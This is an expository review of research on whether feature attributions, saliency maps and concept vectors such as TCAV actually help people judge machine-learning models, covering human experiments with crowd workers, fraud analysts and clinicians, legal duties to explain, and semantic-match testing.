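Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested whether people could tell from saliency maps what a network relied on, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the picture. For one network the caption always named the object, and for another it was always a random word. They then ran each network on pictures without captions. If it still classified them well, it must have relied on the object.

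Fifty crowd workers then looked at maps from one of these two networks. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of the three objects and two methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task they saw four pictures and the maps for them, rated how important the object and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

People who saw the maps correctly identified whether the object or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the object, but people who saw maps from the network trained with correct captions thought the caption mattered more. People who saw maps from the network trained with random captions noticed no clear difference, although those captions contained no information about the class.

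Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had understood the map. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so two people using different methods could draw opposite conclusions about the same network.

This was a small experiment with crowd workers and two networks. Kim and colleagues were also presenting a rival method, TCAV, and did not test whether people read its scores any better. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog classifiers, in which TCAV helped most, provides some of that missing evidence.

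### Random scores as a placebo

If people decide better with an explanation than without one, the information in it may have helped, or having something to look at may have made them look more carefully. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) separated these effects by using attributions made of random numbers, much as medical researchers use a placebo.

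The 796 participants, recruited online, compared models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. In each of ten trials, they saw bar charts of the attributions for two models and chose the one they expected to be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

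Some participants saw SHAP scores, others saw scores from ridge or lasso regression (two kinds of linear model), and the rest saw random scores. Half the conditions used 19 numeric features, and the other half added eight more, most of them categories. The table shows how often people chose the right model:

| Scores shown | 19 features | With 8 more features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
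| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

People can't learn anything from random scores, so something else must explain the 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants picked the model with the smaller error on the example in front of them, despite instructions not to rely on this. That strategy gives the right answer in five of ten trials with 19 features and six of ten with the larger set, which almost exactly matches the placebo groups' results.

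SHAP therefore helped with the larger set of features, by about 9 percentage points over the placebo. Without a placebo group, a researcher would have compared the 69.5% with the 50% expected from guessing and reported a gain about twice as large.

The ridge regression result is more surprising because its scores were faithful, coming directly from the linear model that made the predictions. Yet people who saw them for the larger set did 13.5 points worse than people who saw random numbers. The groups also judged different kinds of model, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a faithful explanation can lead to bad decisions if it distracts people from a better clue.

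### When it helps to agree with the model

In many studies, people see a model's answer and decide whether to accept it. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $a$ the probability that a person accepts a right answer, and $r$ the probability that they reject a wrong one. The person then decides correctly with probability

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,r.$$

Suppose that people accept 80% of a model's right answers and reject 60% of its wrong ones, and that with heatmaps they accept 90% of the right answers but reject only 40% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the heatmaps raise the share of correct decisions from 78% to 85%. If it is right only half the time, they lower that share from 70% to 65%. The heatmaps affect people in the same way in both cases, including making them less likely to catch errors. A study that reports only overall accuracy could therefore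 find a benefit or a harm, depending on how often the model is right on the examples the researchers chose.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a large experiment of this type with 320 lay people. Each participant saw photographs with a network's top answer and its confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM, and a third saw one from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a program that marks the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class.

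Some participants judged everyday ImageNet photographs and others judged breeds of dog. A third of the pictures were ones that the network classified correctly, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network fail. Participants decided correctly in the following shares of cases:

| Shown with the network's answer | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
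|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the heatmaps were not statistically significant. For dogs, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the similar pictures than with confidence scores alone.

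The heatmaps seem more useful when the mix of pictures is realistic. Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. On this mix, a rule that accepts the network's answer whenever its confidence is high enough was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and the best heatmap group was right 88.8% of the time.

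That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that people learned anything about the network, because all three heatmaps, including the one that ignores the classifier, beat the simple rule by about 6 to 8 points. Perhaps a highlight just helps people find the object, which they can then name themselves. This would also explain why heatmaps didn't help with dogs, where lay people could find the animal but often didn't know the breed. On the adversarial dog pictures, every kind of explanation tended to make people agree with the network's wrong answer.

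Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether heatmaps help people more when they overlap well with a box around the object. The correlation was 0.22 at best and often close to zero, so a method's score on box tests is a poor guide to its usefulness. In a small follow-up with machine learning researchers, five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time and six who used similar training pictures were right 77% of the time. Expertise in the methods did not clearly make the heatmaps more helpful, though eleven people are too few to be sure.

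### Fraud analysts who felt surer

Crowd workers have little at stake and may not know the subject. In a 2024 experiment reported in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues instead worked with three professional analysts who review suspicious purchases for an online shop. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it, or pass it to a senior colleague.

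They reviewed 500 real transactions under each of seven conditions. In the first, they saw only the transaction data. The second added a model's risk score, and the next three also showed the six features with the largest attributions, using a different attribution method in each. The last two were placebos, one highlighting random features and the other useless ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

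Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the revenue the shop would lose through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would earn. This measure accounts for the value of each purchase and weights a missed fraud more heavily than a blocked customer.

| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
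| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The risk score made the analysts much faster. Adding real attributions did not significantly change the revenue lost, the accuracy or the number of cases they passed on, and two of the three methods slowed them down by about 15 seconds per case. But the analysts said "I'm sure" over 10 percentage points more often with real attributions than with the score alone. They felt less sure with the placebos than with real attributions, but decided about equally well. They could evidently tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but this didn't help them recognize fraud.

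The experiment is realistic but small. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, or 75 in each condition, so when the share of fraud caught fell from 49% to 39%, the analysts missed about eight more cases. That drop could be due to chance, but the attributions could also have caused it. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos.

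An earlier experiment with the same three analysts had found that explanations increased accuracy. It used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, counted every error equally, and did not let the analysts pass on difficult cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions to match the analysts' real work, and the benefit disappeared.

### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. One of the researchers told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could do this, but that nobody had shown they did.

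The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to MDedge, a medical news service, 226 saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without a prediction, to measure how well the clinicians did by themselves. Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

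The clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. This gain combines the effects of both, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped. With a biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the loss, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the study.

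The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heatmaps that visibly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. So trained readers can be shown a map that is right about what a model relies on and still not recover from the model's mistakes. Perhaps the clinicians didn't look closely, didn't know how to read the map, or found the prediction more persuasive. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these possibilities. The study also used written descriptions of patients, so the results may differ on the ward.

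Explanations have also added little when people already had a good model's predictions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the conditions one after another, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

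The same review also reports more favourable results, but they concern different outcomes. In one survey, 97 clinicians found Grad-CAM maps easy to understand and trusted them. In an experiment with 118 non-experts, counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Neither result shows that the participants would have noticed a wrong diagnosis. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

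*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did find an improvement in accuracy. In remote screening, a system that reliably persuades people to take good advice could be valuable. But the researchers acknowledge that they used only cases in which the advice was correct. In the formula above, $p$ is then 1, and any explanation that makes people more willing to agree will raise their accuracy. The study can't show what the same explanations would do when the advice is wrong.

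A better design would include both wrong advice and bad explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes bad explanations. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the scores among the features and gave clinicians the result as the explanation of an insulin dose, without telling them it had been shuffled. Comparing responses to shuffled and real explanations shows whether clinicians respond to the content or merely to being given an explanation.

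### How few papers test their claims on people

Experiments like these are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the research database Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read these papers, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people. That is 0.7% of all the papers, and only 54% of the 237 whose titles or abstracts seemed to describe such a test.

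The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before a word from a short list, which includes "experiment", "test", "trial" and "interview" but not "study". A paper that called its experiment a "user study" and used none of the listed phrases would count as untested. The abstract of the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues contains none of them, so the search would have missed it. Suh and colleagues also excluded workshop papers. They acknowledge that some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a test on ordinary users.

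They argue that even with a tenfold error, the share would still be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated explanations with users. The two figures come from different collections of papers, but in both, a large majority had no such evaluation.

The existing tests vary in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. The fraud analysts felt surer with real attributions, so they would have called the method explainable, but that answer would not have shown how the attributions affected their decisions.

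### Legal duties to explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this includes an explanation of an individual decision. The law's introductory part mentions such an explanation but is not binding by itself. Rudin added that even if the law required an explanation, it was unclear whether the explanation had to be faithful to the model.

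In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

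The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Once these duties apply, Article 13 will require providers to make such systems transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article prescribes an attribution method or a test of faithfulness.

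Chung and colleagues, who wrote before the court's ruling and quoted a draft of the Act, argue that vague duties of this kind can make matters worse, because companies will use whatever explanation method is available and be satisfied if the results match their expectations. Vendors already sell such methods without making the limitations clear. In 2024, for example, one firm advertised explanations for image models and disclosed only in its technical documentation that the method was LIME. Regulators then treat the requirement as met, and the public trusts the system because it seems to have legal approval, whereas people would at least be wary of a model that came with no explanation.

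Each step is believable, but there is little evidence for the whole chain. Chung and colleagues write that explanations reduced accuracy in the earlier fraud experiment, whereas Amarasinghe and colleagues, four of whom worked on that experiment, describe an increase. The two accounts may use different comparisons. Either way, the experiment measured how analysts respond to attributions and did not test whether a legal duty makes people more trusting.

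A duty to explain also gives rejected applicants a reason they can contest, a benefit these experiments don't measure. Without the duty, a bank could refuse a loan and say nothing. The danger that Chung and colleagues describe comes mainly from accepting any explanation that looks reasonable, and a more specific duty would reduce it. American credit law, which they also discuss, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal and doesn't let them say only that the applicant's score was too low.

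The European court's suggestion has a similar advantage. If a bank says that an extra 5,000 euros of income would have changed its decision, a regulator can enter the higher income and run the model again. A heatmap contains no such definite claim to check. But the bank can still choose which change to mention, so the applicant may not learn about the one that matters most.

Rudin proposes a different duty, that companies not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require them to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Neither rule relies on an explanation that might not match the model, but the stricter one would not apply where no equally good interpretable model exists. In those cases, the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is a reason for regulators to test the model itself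 for bias rather than count on clinicians to notice it in a heatmap.

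## Testing whether an attribution means what it seems to mean

A clinician who sees a saliency map highlight fat in the liver may conclude that the network has learned to recognize fatty liver, a metabolic condition. This is her interpretation of the map, and a single map can't show whether it is right. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that people should test such interpretations on many other inputs.

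### Features with and without a fixed meaning

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, had set out the underlying argument earlier the same year. It has four steps:

1. An attribution is a list of numbers. People can learn from it only by translating it into terms they understand.
2. In a table, each feature has a meaning of its own. A systolic blood pressure of 180 tells a clinician something even if she knows nothing else about the patient. The colour of one pixel tells her nothing, because only a pattern of pixels, such as the shape of a kidney, has a meaning for her.
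3. When she recognizes a kidney under the highlight, she supplies that meaning herself. The network may have responded to something else, and the same highlight might appear on pictures without a kidney.
4. Attributions are therefore usable on tables as they are, but on images only after someone has checked the translation.

A reader's description of an attribution passes the check if the attribution appears in all the cases the description fits, and only in those. Cinà and colleagues call this semantic match. Rudin's husky map fails because the map for "transverse flute" looks almost the same.

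Text falls in between, because many words have a meaning of their own but context can change it. The match also depends on the reader, since a column that is clear to a clinician may mean nothing to a patient.

### Whether tables are safe

For tables, Cinà and colleagues claim only that the reader knows which measurement received the score, whether or not the score is sensible. They illustrate this with Pacmed Critical, a program that an Amsterdam hospital uses to predict how patients will fare after leaving intensive care. It lists the features that raise or lower a patient's risk the most. (Cinà was also affiliated with Pacmed, the company that makes it.) If blood pressure tops the list, a clinician can ask whether it is worrying or just a side effect of a drug that she can adjust.

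To answer this, she also has to know what the score means, and she can't learn that from a clear column name. For example, age may be a suppressor variable that only corrects the blood pressure reading, but a negative score could make her think that old age protects against the disease.

Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that a doctor could decide whether to trust a flu diagnosis by checking which symptoms counted for and against it. Haufe and colleagues object that suppressors often don't fit an expert's expectations, so experts can't simply use their knowledge to accept or reject a model.

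Correlated columns cause a different problem. Medical records often contain both creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and eGFR, an estimate of kidney function that laboratories usually calculate from creatinine. Suppose poor kidney function raises a patient's predicted risk by 6 percentage points and high blood pressure raises it by 4. If the attribution splits the credit for kidney function equally between its two columns, each gets 3 points and blood pressure ranks first. A clinician who looks only at the top-ranked feature would then wrongly conclude that blood pressure raised the predicted risk more than kidney function did.

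Cinà and colleagues cite these same two columns as an example of a pattern within a table, and accept that such patterns need the same check as images. Medical records contain many related measurements, so this exception covers many of the cases they consider safe.

### The procedure step by step

Suppose a network classifies pictures of animals, and its saliency map for one dog seems to highlight the tail. Cinà and colleagues test this impression as follows:

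1. Choose the picture $x_c$ and its attribution $e_c$ as the reference.
2. State a hypothesis $\theta$ about what the attribution shows, such as "the picture contains a tail".
3. Collect the inputs with similar attributions, $X^\epsilon = \{x : d(e(x), e_c) \leq \epsilon\}$, where $d$ measures the distance between two attributions and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance that counts as similar.
4. Collect the inputs that satisfy the hypothesis, $X^\theta$.
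5. Measure how far the two sets overlap, in both directions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|X^\epsilon \cap X^\theta|}{|X^\epsilon|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|X^\epsilon \cap X^\theta|}{|X^\theta|}$$

If 200 of 1,000 pictures contain a tail, and 100 pictures have attribution maps similar to the reference, 80 of which contain a tail, then the precision is 80% and the recall is 40%. If the precision were low, people who took such a map to show a tail would often be wrong. The low recall means that most pictures with tails produce a different map.

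Both numbers depend on the somewhat arbitrary choice of $\epsilon$. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this choice. It is the probability that a random input that satisfies the hypothesis has an attribution closer to the reference than a random input that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the distances, so Cinà and colleagues also report the median distance from the reference, which shows how tightly the attributions cluster. They then repeat the test with other reference inputs, in case the first was unusual.

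### An example with a known interaction

Cinà and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with three features, where the outcome depends on the sign of

$$x_1 x_3 - (1 - x_3)\,x_1 + x_2.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed and $x_3$ is 0 or 1. If $x_3 = 1$, the expression is $x_1 + x_2$, so a larger $x_1$ makes a positive outcome more likely. If $x_3 = 0$, the expression is $-x_1 + x_2$, so a larger $x_1$ makes a positive outcome less likely. No single column contains this reversal, so this kind of pattern needs a test even in a table.

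They trained a random forest, which predicted the outcome almost perfectly, and computed SHAP scores. They picked a reference data point with a negative $x_1$ and $x_3 = 0$, for which both features had positive scores. They hypothesized that the model had learned the reversal, and tested this by checking whether similar attributions came from the data points with $x_1 < 0$ and $x_3 = 0$.

The AUC was 0.99 and the median distance was 0.20. Some attributions were far from the reference only because of their scores for $x_2$, which is irrelevant to the hypothesis. When Cinà and colleagues compared only the scores for $x_1$ and $x_3$, the median distance fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92. They conclude that the match is reasonable.

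The AUC supports this, but the smaller median distance is weak evidence. They used the ordinary straight-line distance, which can never grow when one of the scores is left out. The precision and recall are more informative:

| Largest distance $\epsilon$ | Scores compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All three | 100% | 3% |
| 0.05 | $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 84% | 13% |
| 0.20 | All three | 66% | 42% |
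| 0.20 | $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 53% | 79% |

The reported fractions imply that 314 of the 1,000 data points satisfied the hypothesis, so the perfect precision in the first row comes from only eight of them. In the last row, most of the 314 have similar attributions, but someone who inferred the reversal from one such attribution would be wrong almost half the time. That is still better than picking data points at random, which would give an expected precision of 31%. When Cinà and colleagues added noise to the outcome, the precision in the first row fell to 58%.

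### Shapes, photographs and sentences

For a test on images, Cinà and colleagues used artificial pictures of four to nine coloured squares and rectangles, one of them red. The network had to decide whether the red shape was big or small compared with the others. A shape counts as big if its area exceeds

$$T = \text{Max} - k\,(\text{Max} - \text{Min}),$$

where Max and Min are the areas of the largest and smallest shapes and $k$ varies around 0.29. With areas from 20 to 100 and $k = 0.29$, the limit is about 77.

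The network was right 91.5% of the time. The team measured the share of SHAP credit on the red shape and tested hypotheses such as "at least 10% of the credit is on the red shape" and "less than 5% is on the red shape and the prediction is correct". The AUC was high for all of them. The median distance from reference pictures was about 6 percentage points, even when the red shape got less than 5% of the credit in those pictures, so it got little more than 10% in a typical picture. Even the red, largest and smallest shapes together usually got less than half.

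The useful result is the low share of credit on the red shape. We learn little about the network from the high AUC values, because the hypothesis and the distance both use that share. If the red shape gets 12% of the credit in the reference picture, it also gets about 12% in the closest pictures, so they satisfy "at least 10%" by definition.

The first version of the paper concludes that this strongly suggests a spurious correlation, and the revised version says that it proves one. Even the weaker wording already overstates the evidence, because a network that follows the correct rule also has to compare the other shapes to determine which is the largest, and Shapley values can give those shapes credit. A better test would be to change the shapes that shouldn't matter and run the network again.

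In the revised version, Cinà and colleagues write each hypothesis in the form "if A, then B", where A describes the input and B the attribution, which makes it clear when the hypothesis applies. For example, if a street scene contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, then the crossing gets at least 80% of the credit. They also restate the hypothesis for the artificial table as a claim about the sign of the SHAP score for $x_1$. But they report the same AUC values and median distances as before, so it's unclear which version of the hypothesis those numbers belong to.

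Cinà and colleagues then trained a network to recognize whether a photograph contained a vehicle, which it did with 87.6% accuracy. When the reference pictures gave at least 90% of the credit to the object, the median distance was about 45 percentage points, so the object typically received around half the credit and the context received the rest. They nevertheless conclude that the network focuses on the object and that the context plays no role. They also don't report how much of each picture the object covered. If it covered half, random scores would give the same result.

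The best evidence comes from an experiment on text, because the right conclusion was known beforehand. The team trained two copies of BERT to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. One copy was trained only on questions whose answer was in the first sentence, and the other on questions whose answers were spread evenly over the paragraph. For the biased copy, the attributions gave the first sentence about half the credit or more, wherever the answer was. For the other copy, they usually gave it 10% to 20%.

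When the answer was in the first sentence and both copies found it, their attributions looked alike. Someone who tested only these cases would have missed the bias, so it helps to state when a hypothesis should hold and then also test cases where it shouldn't.

### What readers fill in

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, explain why people add so much of their own when they interpret an attribution. Drawing on psychology, they argue that people understand behaviour by asking what in the world caused it, how the person or machine represented that cause internally, and what would have happened otherwise. An attribution covers only the cause, so readers guess the rest, often by imagining what they would have thought in the machine's place.

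One of their examples is a self-driving car that crashes after mistaking a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign because its camera is dirty. A saliency map of the camera image that highlighted the sign would be faithful, since the sign did affect the car's speed. But a reader would probably assume that the car had recognized the sign correctly but failed to slow down, and would look for the fault in the wrong place.

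They also imagine a classifier that rates restaurant reviews as positive or negative and highlights "Mexican" in "Best Mexican I've ever had!". One reader may think the model responds to a country and compares the word with "Indian". Another may think it responds to a kind of food and compares the word with "fish". Both guesses fit the highlight but lead to different expectations about the next review.

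A semantic match test could help. If the model responds to kinds of food in general, the attribution should highlight "fish" in similar reviews too. Jacovi and colleagues propose stating the missing parts outright and letting people change the input to see what happens. Methods that express a model's internal representation as named concepts can supply part of what is missing.

They count an explanation as successful if the reader's picture of the model stays consistent with further observations, even if the explanation isn't entirely faithful. Success then depends on which observations the reader makes. A radiologist who checks a network only on X-rays from her own hospital could hold a false picture of it for years. Their analysis also concerns an imaginary reader, so it shows what people might fill in, but not how often they do.

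### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, think the trouble starts with the scores themselves. A statistic reduces something complicated to a few numbers, as an average does with a list of incomes. An attribution does this with a function:

$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the data. They say that a statistic has an interpretation if it makes an intuitive idea precise and the connection between the two is clear. This allows people to know which questions it can answer.

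Even a statistic with a clear interpretation is easy to misread. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, but scientists often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for attributions, which are more complicated and, in their view, mostly lack a clear interpretation.

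Their argument for this is that attribution methods are all meant to find the "important" features but give different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. They contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is a good reason to think they capture the intuitive idea.

This shows that "important" is too vague, but we can still use individual methods to answer more specific questions, as we did with the gradient and Shapley values in the investment example. Bordt and colleagues also accept a second kind of argument, which lists the properties any good definition must have and proves that only one formula has them. Lundberg and Lee's proof for Shapley values has this form, but it assumes that someone has already chosen how to treat unknown features.

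The practical advice still holds despite the objection. A program could print "this client's first investment lowers the forecast by 210 dollars compared with the average client's" instead of "first investment: −210". A reader would then be much less likely to think the investment lost money.

Such a sentence isn't enough for a heatmap, because the clinician would learn what a bright pixel means but not whether the bright pixels together show "fatty liver".

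### Limits of the test

The semantic match test works only for hypotheses that someone has thought of. Confirmation bias can also return at this stage, because an analyst who expects the attribution to highlight the tail can try several definitions of "highlights the tail" and report the one that fits. Cinà and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to the wording of the hypothesis, and they recommend trying different versions. They hope to automate the search for hypotheses. They didn't test the procedure on readers, so there is no direct evidence yet that it reduces confirmation bias.

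The test also needs labelled data. To collect the pictures with tails, someone has to mark the tails. The experiments with shapes and photographs used boxes around the objects that came with the data. A hospital would need radiologists to mark fatty livers in many scans, including scans for which the network gave other diagnoses.

The distance measure also needs care, because comparing two heatmaps pixel by pixel would make two highlighted tails look unrelated if one dog faced left and the other right. Measuring the share of credit on the tail avoids this, but it makes the distance depend on the hypothesis. The same dependence made the AUC so uninformative for the red shapes.

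Even a high score can mislead if the data don't separate the hypothesis from its alternatives. Suppose the animals with tails in the collection are exactly the ones with fur. A map that responds to fur would match "tail" perfectly. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs pictures of furry animals whose tails are out of view, or of animals with tails but no fur, such as lizards.

Finally, a match doesn't prove that the attribution is faithful, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge. An edge detector's output could also match "tail" well, so the whole test is worth repeating on a copy of the network with random weights. If the match is just as good there, the analyst has learned nothing about what the trained network recognizes.

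## Explaining a trained model in terms of named concepts

The semantic match test starts with a heatmap and checks whether a concept, such as "tail", describes it. Researchers can also start with the concept and measure whether the network's output depends on it. This gives one score for "striped" instead of a score for every pixel, which spares readers from guessing what a bright patch means. Readers still have to trust that whatever is labeled "striped" inside the network corresponds to stripes.

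### From example pictures to a concept vector

The best-known method of this kind is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their study of saliency-map readers. An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier proceeds as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
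2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer, which are the numbers that the layer's units output.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones by these activations. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards the striped side and has length 1.
4. For each zebra picture $x$, compute how fast the zebra score rises as the activations $a(x)$ move in the direction of $v$:

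$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v,$$

where $h$ is the part of the network that turns the activations into the zebra score.

5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Take a layer with only two units. Suppose the activations of striped pictures scatter evenly around (5, 5) and those of random pictures around (2, 1). The best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two centres, so $v$ points along (3, 4), which is (0.6, 0.8) at length 1. If the zebra score is $h = a_1 a_2 - a_1^2$, its gradient is $(a_2 - 2a_1,\; a_1)$, and four zebra pictures might give these results:

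| Activations | Gradient | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | (−3, 4) | 1.4 |
| (5, 4) | (−6, 5) | 0.4 |
| (3, 6) | (0, 3) | 2.4 |
| (6, 2) | (−10, 6) | −1.2 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score doesn't depend on how large the values are, so a concept that barely raises the output for every zebra gets a score of 1, while one with a large effect on half of them may get only 0.5.

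Kim and colleagues applied the method to two ImageNet classifiers. As expected, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but the concept "female" also mattered for aprons. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that the network relied on arms to recognize dumbbells, presumably because someone is usually holding them.

They also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a relatively high score, and the network often misgraded grade 1 eyes as 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for grade 1. A heatmap of the same retina could have highlighted the aneurysms but would have been harder to turn into an instruction.

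### Vectors that mean nothing

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training many times, typically 500, with different random pictures each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but it failed the test and was correctly rejected.

A meaningless concept can pass the test, because the concept pictures stay the same in all 500 runs. In a network's last layer, for example, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every picture and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the concept is a meaningless set of pictures whose average activation happens to lie one standard deviation further in the zebra direction than that of a typical random set of the same size. The vector will point towards "zebra"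 in about 84% of the runs, and an average score of 0.84 over 500 runs is highly significant.

A better control is to repeat the whole procedure with many random sets of pictures in place of the striped ones. The score for stripes should be more extreme than nearly all the scores for the random sets.

Kim and colleagues ran a known-answer test on the photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. They made one concept vector from photographs of the object and another from images in which all the pixels outside the caption were shuffled. As before, accuracy on pictures without captions measured how well a network could do from the object alone.

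For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the TCAV score for the object was high in all of them. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions in training became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the object. This is good evidence that TCAV can tell two very different concepts apart, a task on which people reading saliency maps did little better than guessing. It is less informative about concepts that usually occur together, such as a toilet and a bathtub. Accuracy without captions is also only an approximate measure of what a network relies on, because a network that can recognize a cab without a caption may still use the caption when there is one.

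### The same concept from different pictures

TCAV has an input that saliency maps don't, namely the example pictures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much they matter. They took one network that recognizes scenes and computed concept vectors for 32 objects from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20K and Pascal. The vectors separated pictures with the object from pictures without it quite well in both collections, with an average area under the curve of 0.92 and 0.88. Yet the two vectors for the same object were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

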